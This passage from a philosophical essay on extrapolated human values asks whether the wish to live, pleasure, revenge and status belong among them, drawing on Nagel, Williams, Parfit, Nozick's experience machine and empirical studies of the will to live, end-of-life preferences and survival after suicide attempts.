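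The exceptions give the best evidence about a particular person. Suppose an old man has no dependants, has finished his life's work and still takes his heart tablets every morning. This is better evidence that he wants to live for its own sake than Ruth's seat belt is that she does. But he may also want to see who wins the World Cup, and every small pleasure like this is another goal he must stay alive to achieve.

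### Reasons to count it

The philosopher William Frankena's well-known list of things that are good in themselves opens with "Life, consciousness, and activity". Arbital uses the list as a starting point for extrapolation, and people can then consider arguments that might change their minds. Life coming first on the list is some evidence that reflective people consider it good, but it is weaker evidence about Ruth, who might read the list and disagree. The list also counts life and consciousness as separate items, and Nagel's coma example suggests that most people would care little about life without consciousness.

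Yudkowsky says CEV must take into account "our wish to live", along with our wish for freedom. He also describes ageing and death as a background rule of the present world, and as the diametric opposite of what he would prefer. This makes the wish to live an input to the extrapolation, but doesn't establish that the wish would remain at the end. Still, it would be surprising if a procedure meant to defend humankind found that almost nobody wanted to be alive.

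Nagel argues that death is bad because it deprives people of the goods of life, not because the state of being dead is itself bad. Bach had more of the good of being alive than Schubert because he lived longer, but Shakespeare has not suffered more from death than Proust, even though he has been dead longer. On this account, survival might seem valuable only as a means to the pleasures and achievements that death would prevent.

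But Nagel counts perception, desire, activity and thought among the goods, which are so general that they more or less make up a human life. He claims that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". If that is true for Ruth, the thirty years far from home are worth something to her even without counting any pleasant days.

Nagel gives little argument for this claim, and some ordinary choices seem to count against it. Many people would happily sleep through a dull flight, even though they would lose several hours of experience. He could reply that they would object to losing a large part of their waking lives, but even if they did, it would be hard to tell whether they objected to losing experience as such or to losing the enjoyable parts.

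Bernard Williams gives another account of why people have reason to go on living in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). He distinguishes conditional desires from categorical ones. A conditional desire is for something a person wants only on the assumption that she will be alive. Ruth's desire for a warm house next winter is conditional, so it gives her no reason to be alive then. A categorical desire, such as her desire to finish the map, does not rest on that assumption, so it would help her decide whether to go on living.

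Categorical desires may explain why most people want to live, even if survival isn't a terminal value for them. If Ruth wants to live because she wants to finish the map, her wish to live derives from her wish to finish. Some categorical desires can be satisfied even after the person dies. Ruth wants her sons to be happy whether or not she is there, and this gives her a reason to live only if living would help them. But Williams's definition also allows the wish to live to be a categorical desire itself. His distinction explains how the wish to live could be derivative, but we would still need the consequences-fixed test to find out whether it is.

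### Epicurus and the time before birth

Epicurus argued that death is not bad for the person who dies. He held that good and bad consist in sensation, which the dead lack. He also reasoned that death has not yet happened to anyone who still exists, and that it leaves nobody to be harmed when it does.

Nagel replies that things can be bad for people who never experience them as bad. A man whose friends betray him has suffered a misfortune even if he never finds out. The natural explanation is that discovering the betrayal would upset him because betrayal is bad, not the other way around. The contented victim of brain injury doesn't mind his condition either. To see what he has lost, we have to compare his condition with the life he had and the life he could be living now.

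An Epicurean can insist that undiscovered betrayal harms nobody. But even if Epicurus was right about harm, that would not show that the wish to live is spurious. People want many things they will never experience, such as their executor carrying out their will. Ruth could accept that death would not harm her and still prefer to live. The argument might relieve her dread, as Epicurus hoped, but he did not think a wise person would stop wanting to live.

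Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, argued that since nobody is troubled by the eternity before they were born, it is irrational to fear the eternity after death. Nagel answers that the two periods differ. If a man had not died when he did, he would have lived longer, so death takes time from him. But he could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born then would have been someone else.

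Nagel admits in a footnote that this answer doesn't fully satisfy him. Robert Nozick suggested imagining that people grow from spores that have existed indefinitely, and that someone finds a way to hatch them thousands of years early. A person who wasn't hatched early would have missed thousands of years of life. She might regret this, but not in the way many people regret their coming death. Nagel suspects this reflects a general difference between our attitudes to the past and the future. Most people, for example, would rather have a painful operation behind them than ahead of them.

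A better-informed person might decide that this preference for the future was a bias. She would then care about the total length of her life, without giving special weight to the years still to come. This would change her wish to live but not remove it, since more years would still make her life longer.

A further difficulty is that people do not count every missed good as a harm. In an example from an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone without a magic lamp misses out on three wishes, but it would be silly to say that lacking the lamp harms them. Perhaps missing the centuries that no human can live is not a harm either. Nagel considers whether dying at 82, as Tolstoy did, might be no misfortune because it is normal for humans, as blindness is for moles. He replies that people, unlike moles, know the good they are losing, and that their own experience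 gives them no sense of a natural limit. He adds that six months of dying in agony would be no less terrible if it happened to everyone.

The lamp example is a better objection to the claim that death is always a harm than to the claim that people want to live, because someone can sincerely want a magic lamp, or a life of 800 years, even if going without it is no misfortune.

Evolution helps explain why the wish to live is so common, but this doesn't make the wish spurious, just as it doesn't make people's love of their children spurious. The explanation might still change how people regard their fear of death. A patient who learns that her panic is an evolved response to danger that occurs even when it can't help her might be glad to lose it, and still want to live as much as before.

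### What a copy would preserve

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that people who want to survive are mistaken about what they want. He imagines that his body is failing and that surgeons can transplant his brain into another body. If half of his brain were enough to preserve his memories and character, he would survive the transplant of that half alone. Suppose the surgeons transplant each half into a different body and both operations succeed. Two people wake up, each with his memories, character and plans.

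Parfit can't be both of them, because they are two different people, and there is no reason why he should be one and not the other. It seems to follow that he is neither, and so no longer exists. But each of the two has everything he would have had if only one operation had worked, and he would have counted that as survival. It would be strange to regard a double success as equivalent to death. Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, rather than identity, the fact that some future person is him.

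These connections are a matter of degree. If Parfit is right, Ruth may have somewhat less reason to care about herself at ninety than about herself next year, because by ninety she will have forgotten much of her present life and given up many of its aims. Parfit found that his own death seemed less bad once he thought of it as the end of certain connections, some of which would partly continue in other people's memories and in the effects of his work.

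The duplication case may only show that people have misdescribed what they want when they wish to live. It doesn't show that the wish is spurious. Arbital advises someone who values heat, and then discovers that heat is only the disordered motion of particles, to go on valuing it under the new description. It recommends treating "people" the same way. If Ruth wants her conscious life to continue, and learns that continuing consists in a certain kind of connection, she can want that connection.

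Ruth might also refuse to revise her wish. Suppose a machine could painlessly destroy her and build an exact replica in the next room, who would finish the map and raise her sons. She might follow every step of Parfit's argument and still not agree to this. If she thinks she is a human animal, she will say that the animal would be dead. A philosopher could call her attachment to identity unreasonable, but she would know every fact about what would happen. Her refusal would pass the test of full information, so a machine acting on her values should not replace her because of an argument she has considered and rejected.

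Bostrom suggests that software agents able to copy themselves may care little about preserving any particular copy, and that the continuation of their goals could be a key part of survival for them. A person who cared only about her projects would resemble such an agent, but Ruth doesn't if she would choose the thirty years without her projects.

### Whether a long enough life would become tedious

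Williams used his discussion of categorical desires to argue that immortality would be bad for us. His example is Elina Makropulos, from a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to someone of her character has already happened, and she is bored, cold and indifferent. In the end she refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

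Williams thinks that anyone who lived forever would eventually run out of things that could engage her, unless her character changed. If it changed enough to give her new interests, her present self would have little reason to look forward to satisfying them. So he thinks it is good that people are not immortal, although dying too soon is still a misfortune. Nagel disagrees and regards death as an evil whenever it comes.

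John Martin Fischer replies in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that Williams overlooks pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can has no reason to climb it again. But people return to music, good food, sex and prayer without tiring of them, if they leave enough time in between. It is hard to know whether this would still be true after ten thousand years. Fischer only needs to show that one endless life could avoid boredom, though, since Williams claims that every endless life would become tedious.

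Even if Williams is right about eternity, his argument doesn't count against Ruth's wish for thirty more years. Each year she might want another, for as long as she stayed interested, and she might also want to be able to stop. A machine could satisfy both wishes by letting people choose to die without pressuring them to.

Elina's case has some bearing on whether survival is a terminal value. If her wish to live faded only because she ran out of other things to want, she probably wanted to live for the sake of those things. But she may still have placed some value on living for its own sake at the end, and found that three centuries of boredom outweighed it.

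### An adviser who would rather be dead

Sobel raises a more troubling fear, that an idealised adviser might think the actual person better off dead. An adviser who knew the best lives available might find an ordinary one too limited to be worth living. Many people react similarly when they imagine an accident leaving them with severe brain damage. If extrapolated values are whatever the idealised self wants for the actual one, then an ordinary person who enjoys her life might have an extrapolated wish to die.

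Sometimes this verdict would be right, perhaps for someone facing months of agony that no drug could relieve. The worrying verdicts are those that depend only on the contrast between the two lives. Yudkowsky has suggested that the contrast matters because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. An idealised self would presumably see an ordinary life as an enormous loss, but a procedure that made the self's evaluations consistent would remove this effect.

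Loss aversion alone can't explain why the adviser would prefer death to Ruth's life. Suppose the adviser's own life is worth 100, Ruth's is worth 40 and death is worth 0. Measured from 100, Ruth's life is a loss of 60 and death is a loss of 100. If losses count double, these become −120 and −200, so Ruth's life is still better. The adviser prefers death only if she measures Ruth's life against her own but counts death as a neutral 0, which is better than −120. Using two different starting points is a mistake that a consistent evaluation would correct.

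Some advisers might avoid this mistake and still believe that an ordinary life has negative value. It's hard to see why knowing more would lead to this view, since Ruth's enjoyment of her work is no less real because someone else has enjoyed more. If an adviser did reach it, the obvious recommendation would be to improve Ruth's life, and anyone able to construct such a well-informed version of her could probably do something to help her.

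There is also reason for caution even if we can't find the adviser's mistake. Yudkowsky would have a machine trust a distant self's instructions less than its warnings. An instruction to end a contented person's life for reasons she can't understand would therefore need an extraordinary degree of certainty, especially since nobody could correct an error afterwards. Ruth's present wish to live should prevail over such an instruction.

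### Dying for someone else

People sometimes give up their lives, which might seem to show that they never valued survival for its own sake. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, and uses it against the theory that people care only about their own states of mind. A defender of the theory may say that she acted for the feeling of importance her decision gave her. Yudkowsky replies that this confuses the value of an action with the value of an outcome. Her decision had a cause in her mind, as every decision does, but the outcome she was trying to bring about was her son's survival.

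People can want something for its own sake and still want something else more. A mother who dies pushing her son out of danger may still have valued her own survival. If saving him is worth 10 to her, she will do it whether surviving is worth 9 or 0, so her choice shows only that she values survival at less than 10. Similarly, a brother who lets his sister die to save the Earth hasn't stopped valuing her life.

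A sacrifice for something trivial would be more revealing. If Ruth had provided for everyone and everything she cared about, and would then die to spare her sons a dull afternoon, she would value her survival very little for its own sake. If she would die only to save one of them from death or serious harm, she could still value it considerably. Most of the sacrifices people admire are of the second kind. Soldiers who throw themselves on grenades do it to save their friends, and many had plans for after the war.

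A machine that treated survival as only a means because of such cases would let people die too readily, but giving survival absolute priority would also be a mistake. In the story *With Folded Hands*, which Yudkowsky mentions, robots protect human life by sacrificing everything else people love. If such robots could save only the mother or her son, they might hold her back from the road, although she would rather die than lose him.

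## What studies show about the stability of the wish to live

If a machine should give weight to a person's survival without letting it override everything else, it needs an estimate of how much that person wants to live. The person's answer may change within a day. Someone who seems to want to live less than before may have answered differently even though their wish is as strong as ever. They may want to live only under conditions that no longer hold, such as freedom from severe pain. Or they may be wrong about how they will feel later. Studies of dying patients, people with severe disabilities and people who survived a suicide attempt give some evidence about which explanation is right, but almost none separate wanting to live for its own sake from wanting to live for other reasons.

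### Ratings taken twice a day

In *Will to live in the terminally ill*, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999) asked cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day throughout their hospital stay. The patients also rated symptoms such as pain, anxiety and breathlessness. The researchers then compared each patient's ratings at intervals of 12 hours, 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days.

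The median change was under 10 millimetres at every interval, which suggests a stable wish. But each patient's largest change averaged 33.1 millimetres over 12 hours, 48.8 over a week and 68.0 over 30 days. A woman who marks 85 on most days and 40 on one bad night will have a median change close to zero and a largest change of 45. A doctor who asked her only once would probably get a typical answer, but might ask on the bad night.

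The best predictors of the will to live were depression, anxiety, breathlessness and a general sense of well-being. According to *Clinical Briefs*, a summary for doctors, depression and anxiety mattered most at first, and breathlessness mattered more as death approached. This suggests that the wish to live depends on these conditions, although losing the wish may itself cause depression.

Only 168 of the 585 patients admitted during the study were both well enough and willing to take part. The sickest and most confused patients are therefore missing, and their wishes may have changed the most. The 30-day comparison also leaves out everyone who died or went home before then.

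*Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* (Julião, Antunes and colleagues, 2025) followed 107 patients in Portugal and Spain who rated their will to live daily for 30 days. The researchers fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings. The will to live stayed high in 54 per cent of patients, moderate in 17 per cent and low in 4 per cent, while it declined in 22 per cent and grew in 3 per cent. Patients with worse symptoms tended to have a weaker will to live. A straight line hides swings that cancel out, so a patient who lost all wish to live for a weekend and then recovered it could still count as steady.

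### Choices about treatment

Doctors more often ask patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation or a ventilator. The answers are indirect evidence of the wish to live, because a patient may refuse a ventilator for fear of the tubes and still want to live.

Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed 59 studies that asked patients about their preferences more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill patients were generally more consistent than older adults without a serious illness, and preferences to refuse treatment were more stable than preferences to receive it.

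*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of these studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the reviews count changes. Murali and colleagues treat a patient as unstable after a single change, however many times the researchers asked. If 15 per cent of the patients who have not yet changed their answer do so at each repeat, 85 per cent will look stable after one repeat but only 38 per cent after six. In the review's better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with about seven percentage points more patients changing their answer, which is consistent with this pattern.

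Some of the changes had recognisable causes. In one study, hopeless patients were more likely to shift towards comfort and away from longer life. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive treatment, a change that accurate information might have prevented. Murali and colleagues also mention projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's present preferences will last. But changes in health had no consistent relationship with changes in preference across the nine studies in Auriemma and colleagues' review that examined them.

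### Life with locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, usually because of a brainstem stroke. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. The 65 people whose answers they could analyse had lived with the syndrome for 1 to 28 years. They rated their well-being from −5, their worst period ever, to +5, the best period of their lives before the syndrome. Forty-seven (72 per cent) gave a rating of 0 or higher, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

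Healthier people expect severe disability to be much worse than this. In *Measuring patients' medical treatment preferences in advance care planning*, more than 60 per cent of patients thought life with the health limitations described to them would be barely livable or unlivable, though only 2.5 per cent thought this of their present health. In *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) report that patients' quality of life is better than caregivers and relatives assume.

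These studies compare different people, so they can't show that anyone mispredicted their own future, though that is the natural explanation. Researchers would have to ask the same people before and after the stroke. Bruno and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the happy patients have changed their needs and values while the unhappy ones hold on to their old ones. If so, a healthy man who says he would hate such a life could be right about his current values.

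Non-response makes the 72 per cent figure uncertain. The share of happy patients would be 28 per cent if everyone missing from the analysis was unhappy, and 89 per cent if they were all happy. Helpers had to pass on the answers, which may have made some patients reluctant to complain. Happiness was also more common among people who had been locked in for longer, perhaps because they had adapted or because unhappy patients died sooner. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, reduced this problem by surveying the same patients twice, six years apart. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that nearly 75 per cent of the 39 patients in that study had a stable or improved quality of life. But the 39 could not include anyone who died before the second survey.

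In the survey by Bruno and colleagues, 58 per cent of patients did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and only about half of the happy patients wanted it. Yet only 4 of the 59 who answered the question about euthanasia, which was illegal in France, wished for it. Perhaps some patients were content to go on living but feared that resuscitation would leave them worse off. Bruno and colleagues don't offer this explanation. They say that the refusals make the reports of happiness harder to interpret.

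### After a suicidal crisis

Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt* (Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues, 2022) combined 41 studies and estimated that 2.8 per cent die by suicide within one year, 5.6 per cent within five and 7.4 per cent within ten. Harvard School of Public Health's *Attempters' Longterm Survival* summarises an earlier review of 90 studies, in which about 70 per cent of people made no further attempt. The danger is greatest early on. *Long term risk factors for suicide in suicide attempters* (2020) followed 1,044 people in Sweden for 21 to 32 years, and more than half of the later suicides happened in the first five years. Demesmaeker and colleagues recommend that prevention services be especially vigilant during the first year.

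These studies start with survivors, so they leave out people who died at their first attempt and had no chance to feel differently. Healio's *Suicide prevalence more than doubles when accounting for index attempt deaths* (2016) describes a study that included them, which followed 1,490 people for 3 to 25 years after a first attempt. Of these, 5.4 per cent died by suicide, more than half of them at the first attempt. Studies of survivors therefore underestimate the danger considerably. Even with those deaths counted, about 95 per cent did not die by suicide during the follow-up.

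*Suicide Attempters’ Reaction to Survival as a Risk Factor for Eventual Suicide* (2005) gives more direct evidence of whether survivors wanted to live than death records do. The researchers recorded whether 393 people who had attempted suicide were glad to have survived, ambivalent, or wished they had died. Those who wished they had died were 2.5 times as likely as the others to die by suicide later. People's feelings just after the crisis therefore helped predict whether they would later die by suicide, but did not determine it.

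Mental illness strongly affects the risk of suicide after an attempt. *Risk of suicide after suicide attempt according to coexisting psychiatric disorder* (Tidemalm, Långström and colleagues, 2008) followed 39,685 people in Sweden and found that schizophrenia was among the strongest predictors of later suicide. But the wish to die may pass before the illness does. *Suicidal Career in Severe Depression among Long-Term Survivors* (Crona, Mossberg and Brådvik, 2013) interviewed 75 people 37 to 53 years after they were hospitalized for severe depression. The 29 who had attempted suicide had mostly done so early in their illness, and they spent more time depressed afterwards than before. The study included only people who lived long enough to be interviewed, so it probably misses those who did worse.

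A suicidal crisis, then, usually depends on conditions that change. The person may also be mispredicting their future feelings, if they are convinced that they will always feel this way, but these studies didn't measure what people in crisis expected.

### Living to 120

Whether people tell pollsters they want a much longer life depends heavily on what the pollsters say about health. In 2013, Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. 38 per cent said they would, though 68 per cent thought most other people would.

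Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, asked 1,000 Americans whether they wanted to live to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely. When promised a youthful mind without a youthful body, or the reverse, respondents chose 85 in 65.3 per cent of their answers. When promised both, 797 people chose at least 120, and just over half of those wanted no limit. About 70 per cent of the people who had chosen 85 when promised only one switched to a longer life when promised both.

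The effect was smaller in a second survey of 1,500 people, in which 74.4 per cent wanted to reach 120 with guaranteed health and 57.4 per cent wanted to without the guarantee. People who have no guarantee can still hope to stay well, whereas a promise of only a youthful mind implies that the body will fail. Donner and colleagues also offered no option between 85 and 120, so someone who wanted to reach 95 could not answer accurately. That probably matters, because Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91* reports an average desired age of 91 in a 2025 survey of 8,750 adults.

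A person who wants to live 120 years if they stay healthy, but only 85 if the later years would be frail, has a stable preference that depends on their health. They may still be wrong about how bad frailty would be, as healthy people seem to be about paralysis.

In *The (Un)Willingness to Keep Living at Very Advanced Ages* (Ribeiro, Araujo and colleagues, 2021), 31.4 per cent of 121 centenarians wanted to live longer, 30.6 per cent did not, and the rest took no clear position. Even this group may have started out keener on life than most, since in *How Long Would You Like to Live?*, a 25-year Japanese study, people who wanted shorter lives were more likely to die during the study, including from cancer and suicide.

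### Which state speaks for the person

Suppose Tom, who is dying of lung cancer, rates his will to live at 85 in the morning and at 20 at night, when he struggles to breathe. Breathlessness may distort his judgement at night, or relief may make him forget each morning what his life has become. The ratings fit both explanations, though an observer who thinks Tom ought to want to live will probably find the first one obvious. More ratings would only show how often he is in each state, and he may see his life more clearly in the less frequent one.

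Breathlessness makes Tom's night worse, so a rating of 20 may be accurate for a night like that. It becomes a mistake if he applies it to all the weeks he has left, including mornings he would be glad to have. Depression can also make people believe that nothing will improve, when treatment might well help. In either case a doctor can treat the condition and ask again, without first deciding which state is the real Tom.

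The usual advice is to trust what a person wants when calm and informed, which in Tom's case means what he wants in the mornings. This is less helpful when two calm states disagree. A healthy woman of 45 may read carefully about locked-in syndrome and write down that she would rather die. Eight years after a stroke leaves her locked in, she may be just as calm and want to live. She now knows the condition from experience and not only from reading, so her later judgement is better evidence of whether the life is bearable. But if she objected to depending on others for everything, she may have understood that well enough beforehand, in which case experience changed her values without correcting a mistake.

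Some people are never calm enough to give a calm judgement, perhaps including the few patients in the Iberian study whose will to live stayed low all month. Calm people sometimes refuse to have their lives prolonged, as about half of the happy locked-in patients did. Anyone who trusts calm judgement has to accept those refusals, and can't treat the refusal itself as a sign of distress.

Trusting the longest-lasting state works well for most suicidal crises, which are short compared with the years that follow. But it would also mean trusting the view the woman held for decades while healthy over the contentment she has felt for only eight years, and trusting despair in someone who has been depressed for most of their life. The Iberian patients whose will to live declined during the 30 days of the study had presumably spent many years before that wanting to live, but they had wanted a healthier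 life.

How long each state lasts also depends on what other people do, since a later state can become the longest only if they keep the person alive through the crisis. Anyone deciding during the crisis can only forecast that later state, using evidence from people who survived and answered questions. For a suicidal crisis, the forecast is strong enough to justify protecting the person, because the danger usually recedes and death would prevent them from reconsidering.

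Bruno and colleagues recommend a similar delay for people who have recently become locked in and ask to die, since their well-being may take up to a year to settle. Tom does not have a year, but his doctors can ease his breathing and ask him on several days, at night as well as in the morning. If he wanted to die each time, even when comfortable, they would have about as much evidence of what he wants as anyone could collect.

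## Pleasure, revenge, status and other disputed candidates

Tom's doctors have to find out whether his answer stays the same. Many other wants are steady, but people still disagree about whether they belong among anyone's extrapolated values. A man may have wanted to outrank his brother for thirty years, but that doesn't show he would want it on reflection. Judging such a want by information, endorsement, stability or origin can lead to different conclusions.

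### Pleasure and the experience machine

Almost everyone wants pleasure, and learning more seldom removes that desire. The dispute is over whether people want anything else for its own sake. According to hedonism about well-being, only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. If people's values also concerned only pleasure and pain, an AI could satisfy those values completely by giving people pleasant feelings.

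The standard argument against the view that people want only pleasant experiences is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine stimulates the user's brain to produce any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, while they float in a tank. In a later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, users enter for life and forget having done so. Everyone else can enter a machine too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. Nozick expected most people to refuse. If they would refuse a machine that gives them more pleasure than real life, they must want something besides pleasant experiences, such as actually writing the novel.

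But people may refuse only because they irrationally prefer things to stay as they are, which psychologists call status quo bias. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. He told students that their lives so far had taken place in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. He told some that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, others that they were really rich artists in Monaco, and the rest nothing about their real lives.

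Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked students to choose for a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has enjoyed the machine far more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. The table shows how many people chose the machine. Its figures for De Brigard's study come from The Chronicle of Higher Education.

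| Study | Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine or stay in reality | 16% of 79 |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for an unspecified life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for life as a rich artist | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | 55% of 77 |
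| Rowland | Boris, with equal pleasure either way | 10% of 81 |

The artist's life is De Brigard's most revealing case, because it offers both reality and plenty of pleasure, yet half the students turned it down, so something else must have kept them in the machine. But each group had only about 24 students, and Rowland points out that status quo bias now favours staying in the machine. Preferring the status quo isn't necessarily a bias, though. Another critic, Basil Smith, argued that by leaving, the students would lose the people and places they knew, which they could reasonably want to keep.

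Weijers's surveys allow a rough estimate of how far status quo bias explains the original refusals. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) divides the rise in acceptance between Nozick's story and Boris's, about 40 points, into three parts. Removing distractions, such as the fear that the machine might break down, added 16 points. Choosing for a stranger added 12, and so did starting Boris with half his life in each world. By this estimate, status quo bias explains about 30 per cent of the rise, or about 60 per cent if choosing for a stranger also raises acceptance by reducing people's attachment to their own lives.

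Even the smaller share is uncertain. In 2011, 60 per cent of respondents chose the machine for Boris when he had lived in both worlds, and 48 per cent when he had not. But in the 2012 survey, the corresponding difference could have been due to chance. Status quo bias probably explains some, but not all, of the refusals.

If people cared only about pleasure, nearly everyone should have chosen the machine for Boris when it was more pleasant, but 45 per cent did not. Rowland suggests that many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. When he made the two lives equally pleasant, 73 of the 81 participants chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 gave that explanation. Its stronger objection is that choosing reality means giving up no pleasure when the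 pleasure is equal, so even someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose it, in case reality matters too. The equal-pleasure result therefore doesn't show how much pleasure people would give up for reality.

These researchers wanted to know what is good for a person, so they counted some answers, such as refusing the machine because of responsibilities to others, as failures to follow the instructions. But that answer is good evidence about extrapolated values, because it shows that the person cares about more than their own pleasure. In a survey for his 2019 talk, Weijers found that 42 per cent of 140 Americans thought it best for themselves to enter a machine. Among another 101, who were told that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, the figure was 68 per cent. Much of people's apparent preference for reality may therefore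 be attachment to particular people.

Pleasure in general passes the tests of information and endorsement for most people, but particular pleasures can fail them. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a businessman who is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all deceiving him for their own gain. His happiness may last as long as the deception does, but he would lose it if he learned the truth. He did want to be happy, but he also wanted a family that loved him, and his happiness depended on believing he had one.

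### Learning to love the machine

Suppose Owen refuses a permanent place in the machine but agrees to try it for a month. He comes out remembering everything and wants to go back for good. Carlsmith's bliss machine thought experiment raised the question of whether wanting to return would reflect insight or addiction. Owen now knows what the machine is like, which is a reason to trust him, but he might have refused the trial if he had known it would make him want to go back.

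*Preference discovery* (2025) describes an online experiment in which people had to try fictitious goods to learn how much each was worth to them. They learned most of their preferences but not all, and tried new goods less often over time. Similarly, someone who never tries the machine may miss something they would value. But the participants had a right answer to discover because the experimenters had set the value of each good in advance, and nobody has set the machine's value for Owen.

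Asking Owen what changed would help. If the machine was much more pleasant than he had imagined, he has learned a fact his old values can take into account, since he already cared about pleasure. If he no longer minds whether his friends are real, the month has changed his values, and his experience of the machine doesn't show that the change was an improvement.

He could also wait six months before deciding, because a craving might fade. If he still wanted to go back after six months among his friends, it would be hard to call the wish spurious, even if the earlier Owen would have been appalled by it. De Brigard (2025) points out in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that users of Second Life, an online virtual world, find meaning in simulated experiences. Their case is milder than Owen's, though, because they can meet other real people there.

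### Revenge and the contented sadist

The desire for revenge often depends on beliefs that could be false. Suppose a drunk driver killed Mara's brother, and she wants him to suffer. She may believe that he feels no remorse, or that his suffering would ease her grief. If she learned that he visits the grave every month, she might stop wanting him to suffer. But she might want it simply because of what he did, and then facts about his remorse or her grief need not change her mind. In that case, whether the wish belongs to her extrapolated values depends largely on whether she endorses it, perhaps as justice, or is ashamed of it.

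Her wish might also fade over twenty years, but that wouldn't prove it was only a passing mood. Grief fades too, and its fading doesn't mean that she never loved her brother.

The experience machine is a useful test for cruelty. Someone who enjoys killing people in a video game may be horrified by a real death. If simulated victims who feel nothing would completely satisfy a person with a cruel desire, he wants an experience, which he can have without hurting anyone. If he insists that his victims really suffer, their suffering is part of what he wants.

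The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula who wants to torture people for fun. Suppose this Caligula knows exactly what his victims feel, and that is what attracts him. He approves of his cruelty, has always felt this way, and has no other value that conflicts with it, so making him more consistent would not change what he wants. *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* finds it unsatisfying to base ethics on a preference for consistency or on avoiding a series of trades that loses money and ends where it began. Caligula could be consistent and avoid such trades while still torturing people.

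His cruelty therefore passes the tests of information, endorsement and stability. Its origin doesn't exclude it either, unless someone implanted it against values he already had. Picturing the suffering more vividly might make people relent if they are cruel because they avoid thinking about their victims, but Caligula thinks about his all the time.

If we defined extrapolated values to include only decent ones, they would describe what we approve of rather than what Caligula wants. Such a definition could also be dangerous, because a machine that assumed everyone was kind deep down might leave him alone with a victim.

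It is better to accept that Caligula values cruelty and deny that this gives anyone a reason to help him. Yudkowsky took this position on Fred's wish to kill Steve, saying he would refuse to carry it out even if it belonged to Fred's volition. CEV wouldn't act on Caligula's wish either, because that wish conflicts with what his victims want.

Caligula is probably a poor model for most cruel people. A man who bullies his employees may hate being humiliated himself, or believe that they deserve the bullying, and either attitude could lead him to change his mind on reflection. It would be a mistake to treat him as a contented sadist without first finding out whether he has attitudes like these.

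### Esteem and rank

A person who wants status may want other people to think well of her, or may want them to rank below her. Suppose Leila, a surgeon, can work at either of two hospitals with the same pay and patients. At the first, her colleagues would rate her 8 out of 10 and the other surgeons 9. At the second, they would rate her 6 and the other surgeons 4. She will choose the first if she cares only about esteem and the second if she cares only about rank. She may not know which matters more to her, because gaining esteem usually means rising above somebody.

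Information can change a wish for esteem. Suppose Leila's colleagues admire her for an operation that someone else performed. If she stops enjoying the admiration when she finds out, she wanted to deserve it. Wanting esteem can also produce other preferences that would not survive new information. Carlsmith imagines Betty, who feels passionate about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came largely from wanting to impress a friend. Betty may still genuinely want her friend's approval.

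Many people would be ashamed of wanting others to rank lower, but competition is an exception. A runner who wants to win a race wants everyone else to finish behind her, though she may also hope that they run well. We could ask how she would feel if her strongest rival sprained an ankle the day before. If she would feel cheated, she wants to excel in a fair contest, but if she would be delighted, she wants to be ahead however it happens, which is harder to endorse.

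The desire for rank can also seem unstable. A man may be content with his salary until he learns that his brother-in-law earns more. His salary still buys what it did before, so his discontent might look spurious. But if he cares about outranking his brother-in-law, he has learned a relevant fact. We can't use the stability test to decide between these readings until we know what he wants the money for.

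Evolutionary origin doesn't distinguish the two wishes either. Our ancestors probably benefited both from being liked and from outranking their rivals, so selection may have favoured both desires.

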